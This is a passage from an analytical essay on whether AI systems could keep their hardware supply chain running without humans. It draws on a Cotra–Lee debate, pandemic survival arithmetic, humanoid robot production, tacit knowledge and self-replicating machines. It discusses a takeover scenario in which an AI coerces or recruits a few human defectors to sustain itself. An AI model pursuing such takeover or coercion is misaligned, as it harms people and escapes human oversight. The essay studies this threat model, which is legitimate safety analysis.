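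### Why the last few percent matter

A supply chain with 99% of its tasks automated will still stop if nobody does the remaining 1%, but it may not stop at once. The useful measure is how long production would continue without them.

Hurricane Helene forced both quartz producers in Spruce Pine to close in September 2024, "with no reopening date in sight", according to the Associated Press' *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024). Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens* reports that the larger producer, Sibelco, was running again about ten days later, and that most chipmakers and their suppliers had enough wafers or ingots in stock to get through a disruption. The short stoppage did little harm, although the mines were essential in the long run. Other deposits also exist, but they are probably less accessible and more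 expensive.

Stocks like these reduce the number of people the chain needs, because one crew can look after several sites if none of the work is urgent. For example, 10,000 sites that each need a worker for one hour in every hundred would require only about 100 people on duty at any time if workers could move between sites instantly. If workers couldn't travel at all, each site would need its own worker on duty, and covering every shift would take several times 10,000 people.

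Lee's estimate is closer to the second case. He argues that the jobs left to people are so scattered that the workers couldn't all live in one town. Cotra thinks general-purpose robots will eventually do these jobs. Until then, travelling crews could do some of them, but the crews would depend on aircraft, fuel and roads, which need workers of their own. Lee therefore seems closer to the truth about today's economy, though his argument is weaker for jobs that can wait a month.

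### How much human help is too much?

AI's independence from people is a matter of degree. An AI population that needs a thousand people is closer to self-sufficiency than one that needs a million. Cotra expects a period when AIs do most of the research and many robots are at work, but people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows how easily machines could replace them.

Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, but there are two ways to count them. One is to assign AI a share of each industry's workforce based on how much of the industry's output it uses. Data centres use about 1.5% of the world's electricity, so AI would account for at most 1.5% of electricity workers. The other is to count everyone whose absence would stop the supply chain. That number is much larger, because a grid can't run with 1.5% of its staff. Tens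 of millions is plausible under the second method, but nobody has calculated it.

A smaller AI population would not need proportionally fewer people. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI's computers could match the output of 7 million human workers, though this median estimate is very uncertain. If the AIs needed only a hundredth of that computing power, they would need fewer power stations and data centres. But producing even one advanced chip would still take a lithography machine, pure quartz and the whole network of suppliers behind them.

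In 2010 the science-fiction writer Charles Stross guessed that human society would need between 100 million and one billion people to maintain the technology of the time. He based the upper figure on the combined populations of North America, the European Union, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). He supported the lower figure by pointing to the number of small specialities. In a passage reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he wrote that civil aviation alone might need half a million people, and that a field with only 500 experts would have to train 20 new ones each year. Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* argues that there is no reason to think a billion would be too few.

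An AI economy could leave out much of what Stross included, such as passenger jets and universities. It might therefore manage with fewer than 100 million people, which fits Cotra's guess. It would still have to provide food, housing and medicine for its remaining workers.

Cotra is most interested in what happens when AI needs few human workers. An AI that needed millions would need the cooperation of a large part of society. If it needed only thousands or hundreds, she argues, a few willing defectors or people it had coerced might be enough to sustain it during a takeover. She thinks it plausible that an AI civilisation could one day have millions of robot bodies and only thousands of human workers. Lee rejects this and says the number of workers could be millions, tens of millions or even hundreds of millions. He accepts that AI could direct unskilled people through cameras and earpieces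 a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he hopes people would refuse.

### If one person in ten thousand survived

The 800,000 survivors Vermeer describes in Scientific American would far outnumber the thousand workers in Cotra's example. But Cotra imagined those workers alongside millions of capable robots, which do not yet exist. The survivors would also be a random mix of ages and occupations, unless their work or location had protected them.

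The table shows how many people in several groups would survive, on average, if the disease killed at random. It uses rounded staff figures and Stross's example of a speciality with 500 experts.

| Group | Alive before | If 99% die | If 99.9% die | If 99.99% die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 8.2 billion | 82 million | 8.2 million | 820,000 |
| Seafarers | 1.9 million | 19,000 | 1,900 | 190 |
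| TSMC employees | 80,000 | 800 | 80 | 8 |
| ASML employees | 40,000 | 400 | 40 | 4 |
| Gudai-Darri workers | 600 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| A speciality with 500 experts | 500 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

If 99.99% of people died, the chance that even one of the 500 experts survived would be about 5%. If chipmaking depended on 100 such specialities, nearly all of them would lose every expert. If 99% of people died instead, there would be a roughly even chance that all 100 still had at least one living expert.

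The survivors would also be far apart. Taiwan would have about 2,300 people, and the chance that anyone was left in Spruce Pine would be less than one in five. The survivors would probably not go hungry at first. If one person in ten thousand survived, a three-month supply of grain for the world's original population would be enough for 2,500 years, so the difficulty would be reaching it before it spoiled.

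Survival might not be random, however. Vermeer thinks communities that isolated themselves would be the hardest to infect. These might be on islands, in polar research stations or on ships, where people know how to fish, farm and repair diesel engines, but probably not how to make chips. Isolation could also save whole teams, which would be more useful to an AI than the same number of strangers spread over a continent. A remote mine that closed its gates in time might keep all 600 of its workers, along with their trucks and workshop. The Gudai-Darri mine also has a solar farm that should supply about a third of its electricity.

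There is little research on what such small groups could keep running. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers a related problem, feeding people after farming has become impossible and society has collapsed. It finds that more than 31,000 American gas wells could each feed over 10,000 people with microbes grown on natural gas, and that many American power stations could each support from tens of thousands to several million. Energy would be plentiful, but every option relies on equipment that small groups would struggle to make and infrastructure they might be unable to maintain. An AI that relied on the same groups would have the same problem, and it would have to compete with their food supply for power and repairs.

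Continuing the species takes far fewer people than continuing its industry. *World ships* (2020), a paper on spacecraft that would carry whole communities to other stars, reviews estimates of the smallest viable founding population. These range from fewer than 100 people, under strict rules about who has children with whom, to several thousand. Stross's lower figure is more than 10,000 times as large as any of them. A population of 820,000 falls between these estimates and Stross's figure, so it could probably last for centuries without ever making an advanced chip.

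Small groups may also lose skills they start with. Farrell (2010), in *The Tasmania Effect*, answered Stross with an idea from the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. After rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia, its few thousand inhabitants appear to have stopped making some of their ancestors' more complex tools. Boyd and Richerson's explanation is that each generation copies skills imperfectly, and a small population has fewer experts to relearn them from. Farrell warned that the argument seemed to rest more on modelling than on direct evidence.

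AI instruction could reduce the number of specialists needed far more than the number of workers. Stross's 500 experts need 20 trainees a year because experts retire and die, whereas an AI could retain knowledge of the subject and teach it whenever somebody needed it. One mechanic taking instructions through an earpiece might repair both pumps and transformers without having trained for either. But the AI would still need a working computer and a radio link to the mechanic, and its instructions might leave out practical tricks that workers never wrote down. And each mechanic could still work in only one place at a time.

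With 820,000 scattered survivors, restarting the whole AI production chain would probably take at least several generations, unless robots did most of the work. Keeping one site running is much more realistic. A few hundred people living beside a dam and a data centre could clear the water intakes, replace pumps and move good chips into working racks for as long as spare parts lasted. If an AI told them what to do, few of them would need technical training.

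## Whether robots can replace human hands

If nobody survived beside the dam, robots would have to clear the intakes, replace the pumps and move the chips. Factories built tens of thousands of humanoid robots in 2026, and the cheapest cost less than a small car, but few if any could do a mechanic's job. Roboticists disagree about whether the main obstacle is the robots' hands or the AI that controls them.

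### What repair work requires

To replace a worn bearing in a cooling pump, a mechanic closes the valves on either side, unbolts the casing, pulls the old bearing off its shaft, presses on a new one and reassembles the pump. If a bolt has seized, the mechanic braces against the floor and pulls hard on a wrench, then eases off the moment the bolt gives. Another bolt may be behind a pipe, where the mechanic has to find it by feel. When putting the bolts back, the mechanic can feel if one has started at a slight angle, because it turns stiffly, and backs it out before it ruins the thread.

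Work in a data centre can need both strength and delicacy. A server with eight AI chips can weigh over 100 kilograms, so technicians move it with a lift, but some of the cables behind it end in small clips that break easily. Elsewhere, a robot might have to climb a ladder or carry a heavy part across a wet floor in both hands.

The robot also has to last. Lee points out that a human body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years in a wide range of situations, and that a cut finger heals. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Short battery life is probably easier to solve than the need for repairs. The Chinese company UBTech has shown a humanoid that swaps its own battery in about three minutes, so a robot near a charging station could work for most of the day.

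### The body or the AI

Cotra asked Lee whether humanoid robots are not yet useful because they have bad bodies or bad brains. She leans towards brains, which she thinks were also the problem with self-driving cars. If she is right, a software update with better AI could make existing robots much more useful. If the bodies are the problem, somebody has to design and build new ones.

One way to tell whether a robot is limited by its body or its AI is to have a person operate it remotely. If a skilled operator can finish a repair using only the robot's cameras and grippers, the body is good enough for that repair and the AI needs to improve.

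In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck in replacing human hands with robots. Binder notes that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery remotely. Some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, which is two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance.

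These examples show that crude grippers can do a lot of skilled work, though perhaps not all of it. Engineers often arranged the workplace around the remote manipulator, and an amputee with a hook can still feel forces through the arm and may have a second hand to help. People controlling robots remotely also struggle to do more with the fingers than open and close them, according to the roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Rodney Brooks quotes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. From videos, Holson estimates the robots' accuracy at about one to three centimetres, which is enough for folding a towel but not for starting a bolt.

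### How robots learn to use their hands

Most control models learn by imitation. An operator steers a robot through an activity lasting 10 to 30 seconds and repeats it hundreds of times. The operator does this with a virtual-reality headset or by moving a second copy of the robot's arms. A computer records the camera images and the position of each joint. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the operator's next movement from the images. When the robot works alone, the network generates a short stretch of motion, then uses new images to generate the next.

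The most general systems are *vision-language-action models*. They start from a network already trained on text and pictures from the internet, so a person or another AI can tell the robot in words what to do. Engineers then train the network on demonstrations of many tasks, often from several types of robot. Some developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the robot practises and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Tesla and Figure, two American humanoid makers, have tried to replace many robot demonstrations with video of people. According to a press report that Brooks cites, Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they folded shirts and picked things up.

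Imitation works less well on long jobs because errors add up. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 50-step repair without a mistake only about 61% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to 95%. Retrying can fix some mistakes, such as dropping a bolt, but not others, such as snapping one off in the pump.

### Brooks on touch

Brooks, whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, thinks this training leaves out the most important information, which is touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration at Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times as long. She fumbled repeatedly and could not pick up a match that had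 fallen on the table, although she could still see it and feel the forces in her muscles.

Humanoid makers hope that enough data will solve this, as it did for speech, images and text. Brooks replies that engineers in those fields first put the data into a form that suited the problem. Speech systems, for example, split sound into frequency bands using methods that telephone engineers had developed to keep speech intelligible. Nobody has a comparable way to record touch, store it and play it back. In 2025, he expected it to take more than ten years for anyone to profitably deploy a humanoid with even minimal dexterity.

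One of Brooks's readers objected that the woman had learned to light matches with feeling in her fingers and then suddenly lost it, whereas a robot that had never had touch might learn to do the same job using other signals. Another reader pointed to a woman who was born without a sense of touch and yet manages everyday tasks and has a job. Brooks answered that she works as a law clerk, and that factory workers constantly do things she could not, such as reaching into a space they can't see and picking out the right object.

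Robots could also have touch sensors. At MIT, Pulkit Agrawal's group fixed a robot hand to a glove, about ten centimetres from the wearer's hand. The robot's fingers copy the wearer's and contain sensors that record what they touch. Brooks welcomes such work and says he is criticising only training that relies on ordinary cameras alone. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that method, but a weaker reason to doubt that robots will become dexterous.

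Results since then also suggest that robots can do more with cameras than Brooks expected. He had pointed to fifteen challenges from Holson that any eight-year-old could manage, such as hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within months, the American company Physical Intelligence trained robots with two-fingered grippers on several of them, including turning a key in a lock and washing a greasy pan. The robots succeeded in about half of their attempts. The company had first collected demonstrations of each task, so the results don't show whether the robots could do unfamiliar work. A success rate of about half would also be too low for repairing machinery, where failed attempts can ruin parts.

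The same company had tested an earlier model, π0.5, on tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The more homes the engineers included in training, the better the robot did in new ones. With about 100 training homes, it did almost as well as a model trained in the test home itself. This is encouraging for a robot that has to work in an unfamiliar pump room, though adapting to a new room is easier than doing a new kind of job.

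### How many robots there are, and what they do

The official count of humanoid robots is the lowest. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales of full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) at about 7,000, based on a sample of suppliers and excluding robots for research and entertainment. Market researchers, who mostly count more kinds of robot, report higher numbers. Fortune (2026) cites a figure of more than 13,000 from the research firm Omdia, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* puts installations at 16,000.

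Production then rose steeply. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts worldwide shipments in the first half of 2026 at about 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted over 22,000, and the research firm IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier (2026) in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. China's own figures are higher. A vice-minister of industry said the country made about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and over 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and would make over 100,000 in the full year, according to 刘 (2026) in *人形机器人将迎产业化关键节点 预计全年产量超过10万台*. Some of the gap may come from robots made but not yet shipped, and from different definitions of a humanoid.

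The newest count, also from Counterpoint, is more than 38,000 humanoid robots shipped in the first nine months of 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Ведомости in *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Over 16,000 of those shipped in the third quarter. At the average pace of those nine months, the year's total would be a little over 50,000, roughly three times the 2025 figure.

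Most of these robots do not do industrial work. In the first half of 2026, entertainment, research and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments, while manufacturing accounted for 13% and warehouses 5%, according to Counterpoint Research. Factories and warehouses together received about 4,000 robots. The International Federation of Robotics says most current uses are specialised and often need a human operator. The need for operators supports Cotra's view that control is currently the bigger limit, since an operator would be unnecessary if the AI could use the body as well as a person can.

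Humanoid robots are already cheap. Binder puts the price of the G1, a child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, at about $13,500, and says Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-size one. But a robot as small as the G1 can lift only a few kilograms with each arm. Advanced models cost about three times as much as entry-level ones, according to the consultancy Roland Berger's *Humanoid Robots 2026* (2026).

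### Factory trials and breakdowns

In one of the better-documented factory trials, which ended in 2025, Figure's humanoid robots took sheet-metal parts from a rack at a BMW plant in South Carolina and set them on a fixture for welding. Figure reported that over about eleven months the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts and ran for more than 1,250 hours, eventually in ten-hour shifts on weekdays. The forearm, which packs many joints and cables into a small space, failed most often.

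In the trial, humanoid robots kept up with a real production line, but they repeated a single job, and the company's engineers were there to repair them. Their total running time was only about as many hours as one person works full-time in seven months.

Newer deployments are larger, but robot makers have released less detail about them. 凤凰网's *2026上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300% 前五均为中国厂商* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the largest maker, has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts, and that its competitor Galbot announced in March 2026 that it had successfully tested a robot on a line at the battery maker CATL. Galbot's industrial model has wheels and two arms. Morgan Stanley thinks the industry's main problem has shifted from making robots to getting them to keep completing tasks in real workplaces, according to the financial news site 金融界's *我国人形机器人年产量或破10万台* (2026).

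The most useful number would be how long a robot works between breakdowns, and none of these companies seems to have published it for a whole fleet. Lee thinks this matters more than whether a robot can do a task once. If a robot has to go back to the factory every week because its elbow motor wears out, nobody will buy it. The International Federation of Robotics also lists high maintenance costs as one reason humanoids are not spreading faster.

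Without people, robots would have to repair one another. If a robot works for *T* hours between breakdowns and another robot needs *R* hours to repair it, repairs take up a fraction *R*/*T* of all robot labour. If each repair took eight hours, robots that broke down after every 40 hours of work would use a fifth of their labour on repairs, while robots that ran for 1,000 hours would use less than 1%. If clumsy robots took 40 hours over each repair and still broke down after every 40 hours of work, they would have no time for anything else. A population of robots could therefore tolerate fairly poor reliability, as long as it had spare motors and the robots were dexterous enough to fit them quickly.

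### Slow spread, and machines with bigger knobs

Lee also doubts that robots will spread as fast as their abilities suggest. Six years before his discussion with Cotra, he visited a university campus where wheeled, box-shaped robots from the company Starship delivered lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. The company has since grown a lot, but its robots are still rare in most places. He also says that Waymo's self-driving cars handled 99% of situations correctly ten years ago, and that it was very hard to predict how long reaching 99.99% would take.

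He suspects that thin margins partly explain what happened with Starship. An AI with no customers would not need a profit, so it could run robots that would be too expensive for a delivery company. It would also have no safety rules to follow. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away from a full-size walking robot, because doubling a robot's height makes it about eight times as heavy and its fall correspondingly more dangerous. In an empty power station, a fall could wreck the robot or break a pipe, but it couldn't injure anyone. Costs and safety rules still matter before the catastrophe, because they affect how many robots would be in useful places when people died.

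Lee suggests that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines to have bigger knobs. Binder would eliminate some of the gripping by mounting tools directly on a robot's arm. Brooks predicts that in fifteen years, the robots people call humanoids will have wheels, one to three arms, and often a two-fingered gripper or a suction cup instead of a hand.

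New data centres would be a good place to start designing buildings for robots. A builder could lay flat floors throughout, fit each server with a handle that suits a gripper, and use connectors that slide together without careful alignment. Companies might do this just to save on wages. Old power stations would be harder to convert because their thousands of valves, hatches and fasteners come in many designs, so an AI would need fairly dexterous robots for the work.

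Clumsy robots could also replace whole machines instead of repairing them. Swapping a pump takes a hoist and a few large bolts, whereas changing its bearing is fiddly. But replacing pumps would use up the spares much faster.

Machines of steel and plastic may also never match a human hand. Lee compares the problem to flight. Aeroplanes outperform birds in some respects, but nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can also land on a branch. Cotra suggests that, because of the advantages of biological bodies, very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Nobody has built such machines, so there is little evidence about how long it would take to develop them.

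### Counting by doubling

Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extend the trend in robot production to the number of robots that AI needs, if everyone agreed that a robot's body was as good as a person's and output was doubling every year. Lee accepted that costs fall predictably as production grows, but again raised the problem of repairs.

If output is 50,000 robots in 2026 and doubles every year, output *n* years later is 50,000 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>. If every robot lasts one year, the number in working order at the end of a year is that year's output. If every robot lasts five years, it is the total output of the last five years. The lower half of the table starts from 9,000 robots, the 18% share that goes to factories and warehouses. These figures exclude robots made before 2026.

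| Output in 2026 | Service life | One million working by the end of | 100 million working by the end of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 1 year | 2031 | 2037 |
| 50,000 | 5 years | 2030 | 2036 (99 million) |
| 9,000 | 1 year | 2033 | 2040 |
| 9,000 | 5 years | 2032 | 2039 |

Making robots last five times as long brings each date forward by only one year, because when output doubles annually, about half of all the robots ever made are less than a year old. This seems to favour Cotra, but only while output keeps doubling. Keeping 100 million robots at work would take 20 million new ones a year if each lasted five years, but 100 million if each lasted one year, which is more than the number of motor vehicles the world makes annually.

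Forecasters expect growth a little slower than this. IDC (2026) predicts shipments of over 510,000 in 2030, whereas repeated doubling from 50,000 would give 800,000. Installations of industrial robots have grown much more slowly. The International Federation of Robotics reports that factories installed more than 600,000 in 2025 and expects 806,000 in 2029, an increase of about a third in four years.

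Lee estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the characteristics of a human to 100 million or a billion robots. The table gives 10 to 14 years for 100 million, so he and Cotra roughly agree on how long this stage would take. They disagree about whether the robots of 2026 are good enough to count as the start. Lee also said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Output roughly tripled in 2026, which is some evidence against him, although most of the new robots went to shows, laboratories and visitor attractions. He wanted to see costs fall and repairs become easier as well, but there is much less information about repairs.

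Service life would matter far more after a catastrophe, when production had stopped. Suppose annual robot production doubled every year from 50,000 in 2026, and everyone died at the end of 2030. If robots lasted one year, 800,000 would be working at that point, and all of them would fail within the next year. If they lasted five years, about 1.5 million would be working. Nearly all of these would still work a year later and about half after four years, but none after five. To last longer, the robots would have to repair one another or make new ones.

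## Skills that are not written down

A robot with perfect hands would still have to know what to do with them. AI Impacts points out that most people have fully capable hands but find particular skills hard to learn. Chipmakers, like many other industrial workers, learn much of their job from colleagues, and nobody has written all of it down. Manuals and textbooks would survive a pandemic, but an AI that read all of them would still miss some of what these workers know.

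### What tacit knowledge is

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of *tacit knowledge* and later summed it up in the phrase "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can stay upright without being able to explain how. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, the sociologist Collins (2001) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but cannot or have not set out in formulae, diagrams or instructions. In *Tacit Knowledge, Replication, Expertise, and Democracy*, Collins and Evans also count the bodily skill needed to build and handle equipment as tacit knowledge.

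Tacit knowledge would disappear with the workers unless a machine had already learned it. People can mistake trade secrets and missing documents for tacit knowledge, because all three leave a newcomer stuck. But a trade secret is often in somebody's files, which an AI could read if the disks still worked and nobody was left to guard them. A missing document is one that somebody could have written or kept, and good records stay useful for a long time. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) still draws on the production records of Rocky Flats, a closed weapons plant whose staff documented every process in detail.

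Experts leave things out even when they are trying to help. Collins explains that they may not realise that one of their habits matters, or that a visitor needs to be told about it. Some skills are easy to demonstrate but hard to describe. People cannot explain others at all, such as speaking grammatically, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone ever could. AI may not need an explanation, since neural networks learned to recognise faces from examples, without written rules. After a catastrophe, though, no workers would be left to provide new examples.

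### Lasers and sapphire

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure, where an electric current tends to jump through the gas as an arc instead of spreading evenly. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed seven British laboratories that had built or were building copies, and five in North America. He reports that nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. In an interview published decades later, Fetz and Collins say that people whose lasers looked right but did not work had not spent time with anyone whose laser did.

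The missing details were often mundane. One laser worked because of a property of its transformer that builders then thought insignificant. Another laboratory received equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and got the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it could not manage. Meanwhile, a second British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

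This was partly due to secrecy, since the laboratories were competing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that its articles contained enough to prove what it had done but never enough to let anyone repeat it. Reinvention was also possible. One British and one French laboratory built a more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians did.

A measurement on sapphire took much longer to copy. Around 1980, physicists in Moscow began reporting that their sapphire crystals, once set vibrating, rang for an exceptionally long time. No other laboratory got within a factor of eight of their best result until 1999. A team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow and then hosted one of the Russians for a week. The team then tried 20 ways of suspending a crystal he had left behind, and still failed. When they emailed him, he checked his notebooks and found that the crystal was not as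 good as he had said. They succeeded the next summer, when he came back with another one. The Cold War and Western doubts about the results account for part of the 20-year delay. But an AI working alone could not have asked him about the crystal, and might have kept testing it.

### A material the US government forgot how to make

The US agency that maintains nuclear warheads stopped making a classified material called Fogbank in 1989 and needed more of it in 2000. GAO, the government's audit office, found that the agency had kept few records and that almost everyone with experience making Fogbank had left. Only a small pilot plant remained. The agency allowed two years to relearn the process in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. Problems with the final batches then helped delay the first refurbished warhead by a year, to September 2008, and added $69 million to the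 cost.

The new Fogbank was too pure to work, according to TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, which draws on an article in a Los Alamos journal. The old process had left in an impurity that the material needed. Nobody had documented or controlled that impurity, so even a complete set of the original instructions might not have helped. Engineers had to discover what it did and change the process to restore it.

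The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that GAO's findings show terrible management, not a lack of expertise. The agency responsible for Fogbank said, in a reply the Center reproduces, that retirements had made the job harder. Bad management probably explains most of the delay, but the agency had always expected to need time to relearn how to make the material. Eight years passed between the decision to make Fogbank again and success, but work in the new factory took only about two years, close to the original estimate.

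### From Taiwan to Arizona

TSMC already had the documents, the experts and the equipment suppliers when it announced in 2020 that it would build chip factories in the United States, but it still fell behind. In July 2023 it postponed mass production in Arizona to 2025 (Gordon, 2023, *TSMC complains it can’t find enough skilled workers*). Its chairman blamed a shortage of people who knew how to install equipment in a chip factory, and the company sent hundreds of experienced workers from Taiwan (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*). More than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers eventually went on three-year postings, according to press reports collected by SemiWiki.

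The head of ASML said at the time that people in only a few places had refined the skill of building these factories over decades (EMSNow, *TSMC delays US chip fab opening, says US talent is insufficient*). Arizona also lacked Taiwan's network of suppliers, so TSMC had to build one from scratch, according to a New York Times article quoted by New Savanna (2024).

Once the experts had arrived, the transfer went well. By October 2024, the Arizona factory's yield, the share of its chips that work, had passed Taiwan's, according to Fortune (2024). *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first factory was increasing production and contributing to profits by July 2026, after five years of construction. Disputes over labour and safety caused some of the delay, so it is hard to say how much was due to missing skills. The case suggests that skills can be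 transferred when 1,000 experts can be flown in to teach them, but it provides less evidence about what would happen without any experts.

### If every chip worker vanished

In his discussion with Cotra, Lee imagines that every employee of the semiconductor industry disappears, while the machines and textbooks remain and the rest of humanity tries to restart the factories. He thinks this restart could quite possibly take decades, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular problem.

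The historical cases suggest that a determined team can usually relearn one difficult process in a few years. But an advanced chip goes through more than 1,000 steps, and small losses multiply. If each of 1,000 steps spoils 0.1% of the chips, 37% will work at the end, but if each spoils 1%, only about one in 23,000 will.

The new staff would have some advantages. Many machines would still have their last settings, and the staff could start with older, simpler chips. A reasonable guess is that they would need a few years to make simple chips and 10 to 20 years to make the most advanced ones. An AI would have a harder task after a pandemic, because the people who supply the factories with power, chemicals and spare parts would be gone too.

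### What AI could learn beforehand

Cotra replied that developers would already have trained AI on this work, because automating it is profitable. Lee was not sure that it is. He said that if a factory ran no faster without people, its owner would save only their wages. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories, since AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make. Lee then suggested that the main obstacle to new factories might be the difficulty of moving tacit knowledge to America. If so, an AI that had learned the skills would be extremely valuable, which supports Cotra's claim that automating the work is profitable.

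Clara Collier, who moderated the discussion, pointed out that companies have less reason to train AI on the many obscure processes that supply a chip factory. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to handle those processes.

AI has already learned some jobs that used to depend on operators' experience. In 2022 an AI from the Japanese company Yokogawa ran a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days without human intervention. Operators had previously adjusted the valves by hand because standard automatic controllers did not work well enough. Engineers trained the AI on a simulator and checked it against past sensor readings. In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco reported that several such AI controllers had cut steam use at a Saudi gas plant by 10% to 15%. In both cases the AI only read sensors and moved valves, and people still maintained the equipment.

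Machine logs could preserve more of what workers know. Chipmaking machines record temperatures, pressures and gas flows for each wafer, and an AI could search these records for patterns that engineers had missed. But a log contains only what somebody chose to measure. A log from the old Fogbank factory would have included the impurity only if a sensor had measured it. Records from the laser laboratories might have shown how precisely each one machined its electrodes, but they would not have shown that a banister rail was good enough.

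AI has a large advantage over human apprentices because it can copy its skills to every robot of the same design without putting them into words. Collins found that only people who had built a working laser could teach others to build one, and each new builder had to learn the skill afresh. But if one robot had learned to service a lithography machine before the catastrophe, thousands of the same design could do it afterwards.

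### Learning by trial and error

Cotra also thinks a capable enough AI could learn unfamiliar work by reading textbooks and improving through trial and error. Laboratories run by AI have tried this on a small scale, with mixed results. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reportedly made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Outside chemists who re-examined the data concluded that it had discovered no new materials, partly because its software had misread the measurements. An AI working alone would also need the skill of recognising its own failures.

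Later systems learned faster or on a larger scale. In 2025 a team at North Carolina State University described a laboratory that varies a chemical mixture continuously and measures it as it flows, without waiting for each reaction to finish. In the same time, it collected at least ten times as much data as the team's earlier method. In 2026 OpenAI and the company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that the AI model GPT-5, designing experiments for a robotic laboratory, had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40%. The work took about 36,000 reactions, and people still loaded the supplies.

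In a 2023 experiment closer to chipmaking, researchers at the equipment maker Lam Research asked engineers and algorithms to tune a simulated process for etching holes in a wafer, and charged them for every test. The best engineer reached the target for $105,000. Algorithms starting from scratch beat that cost in fewer than one attempt in twenty. When the engineer did the early work and an algorithm finished it, the cost fell by about half. The algorithms had no prior information about etching, so a 2026 model, which has been trained on the textbooks, would probably start much closer to the target.

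### Why mistakes would cost more afterwards

All these laboratories could order more chemicals and replace broken equipment. After a catastrophe, each failed attempt would use up supplies that nobody was making any more. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits, typically keeps for only six months to a year. An advanced wafer takes about three months to make, so an AI could complete at most about four runs, one after another, before the photoresist expired. Cold storage might make it last longer, but otherwise the AI would have to learn to make photoresist. A clumsy repair could also ruin a mirror in a lithography machine, and the only replacement would have to come from another machine.

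An AI could save supplies by practising in simulation, testing a few steps at a time and starting with old machines that it could do without. But some faults show up only in finished chips. Suppose there were 20 such faults and each took three attempts to fix. At three months per attempt, fixing them one by one would take 15 years, and working on five at a time would take three years. An AI that had trained on the work beforehand might need only one attempt per fault. Working on five at a time, it would then finish in a year, which is about when the last of the photoresist would expire.

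## Whether a machine economy could reproduce itself

If the photoresist ran out, an AI would have to make more. That takes a chemical plant with pumps and steel vessels, and the factories that make pumps and vessels need machine tools, bearings and electricity. These dependencies are eventually circular, since steelworks need machine tools and machine-tool factories need steel. An economy without people could last indefinitely only if it could produce everything it used. If it could, it could also grow, at a speed that economists can estimate.

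### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

The mathematician John von Neumann was the first to work out seriously how a machine could build a copy of itself. A common objection is that such a machine would need a description of itself, and because the description is part of the machine, it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end.

Von Neumann's machine avoids this problem by duplicating its instruction tape without interpreting it, so the tape never has to describe itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) explains that the machine operates in a "sea" of spare parts and follows the instructions on the tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one the tape specifies, and throws it back if not. Once it has assembled a complete copy of itself, it duplicates its tape onto the copy's blank one and switches the copy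 on.

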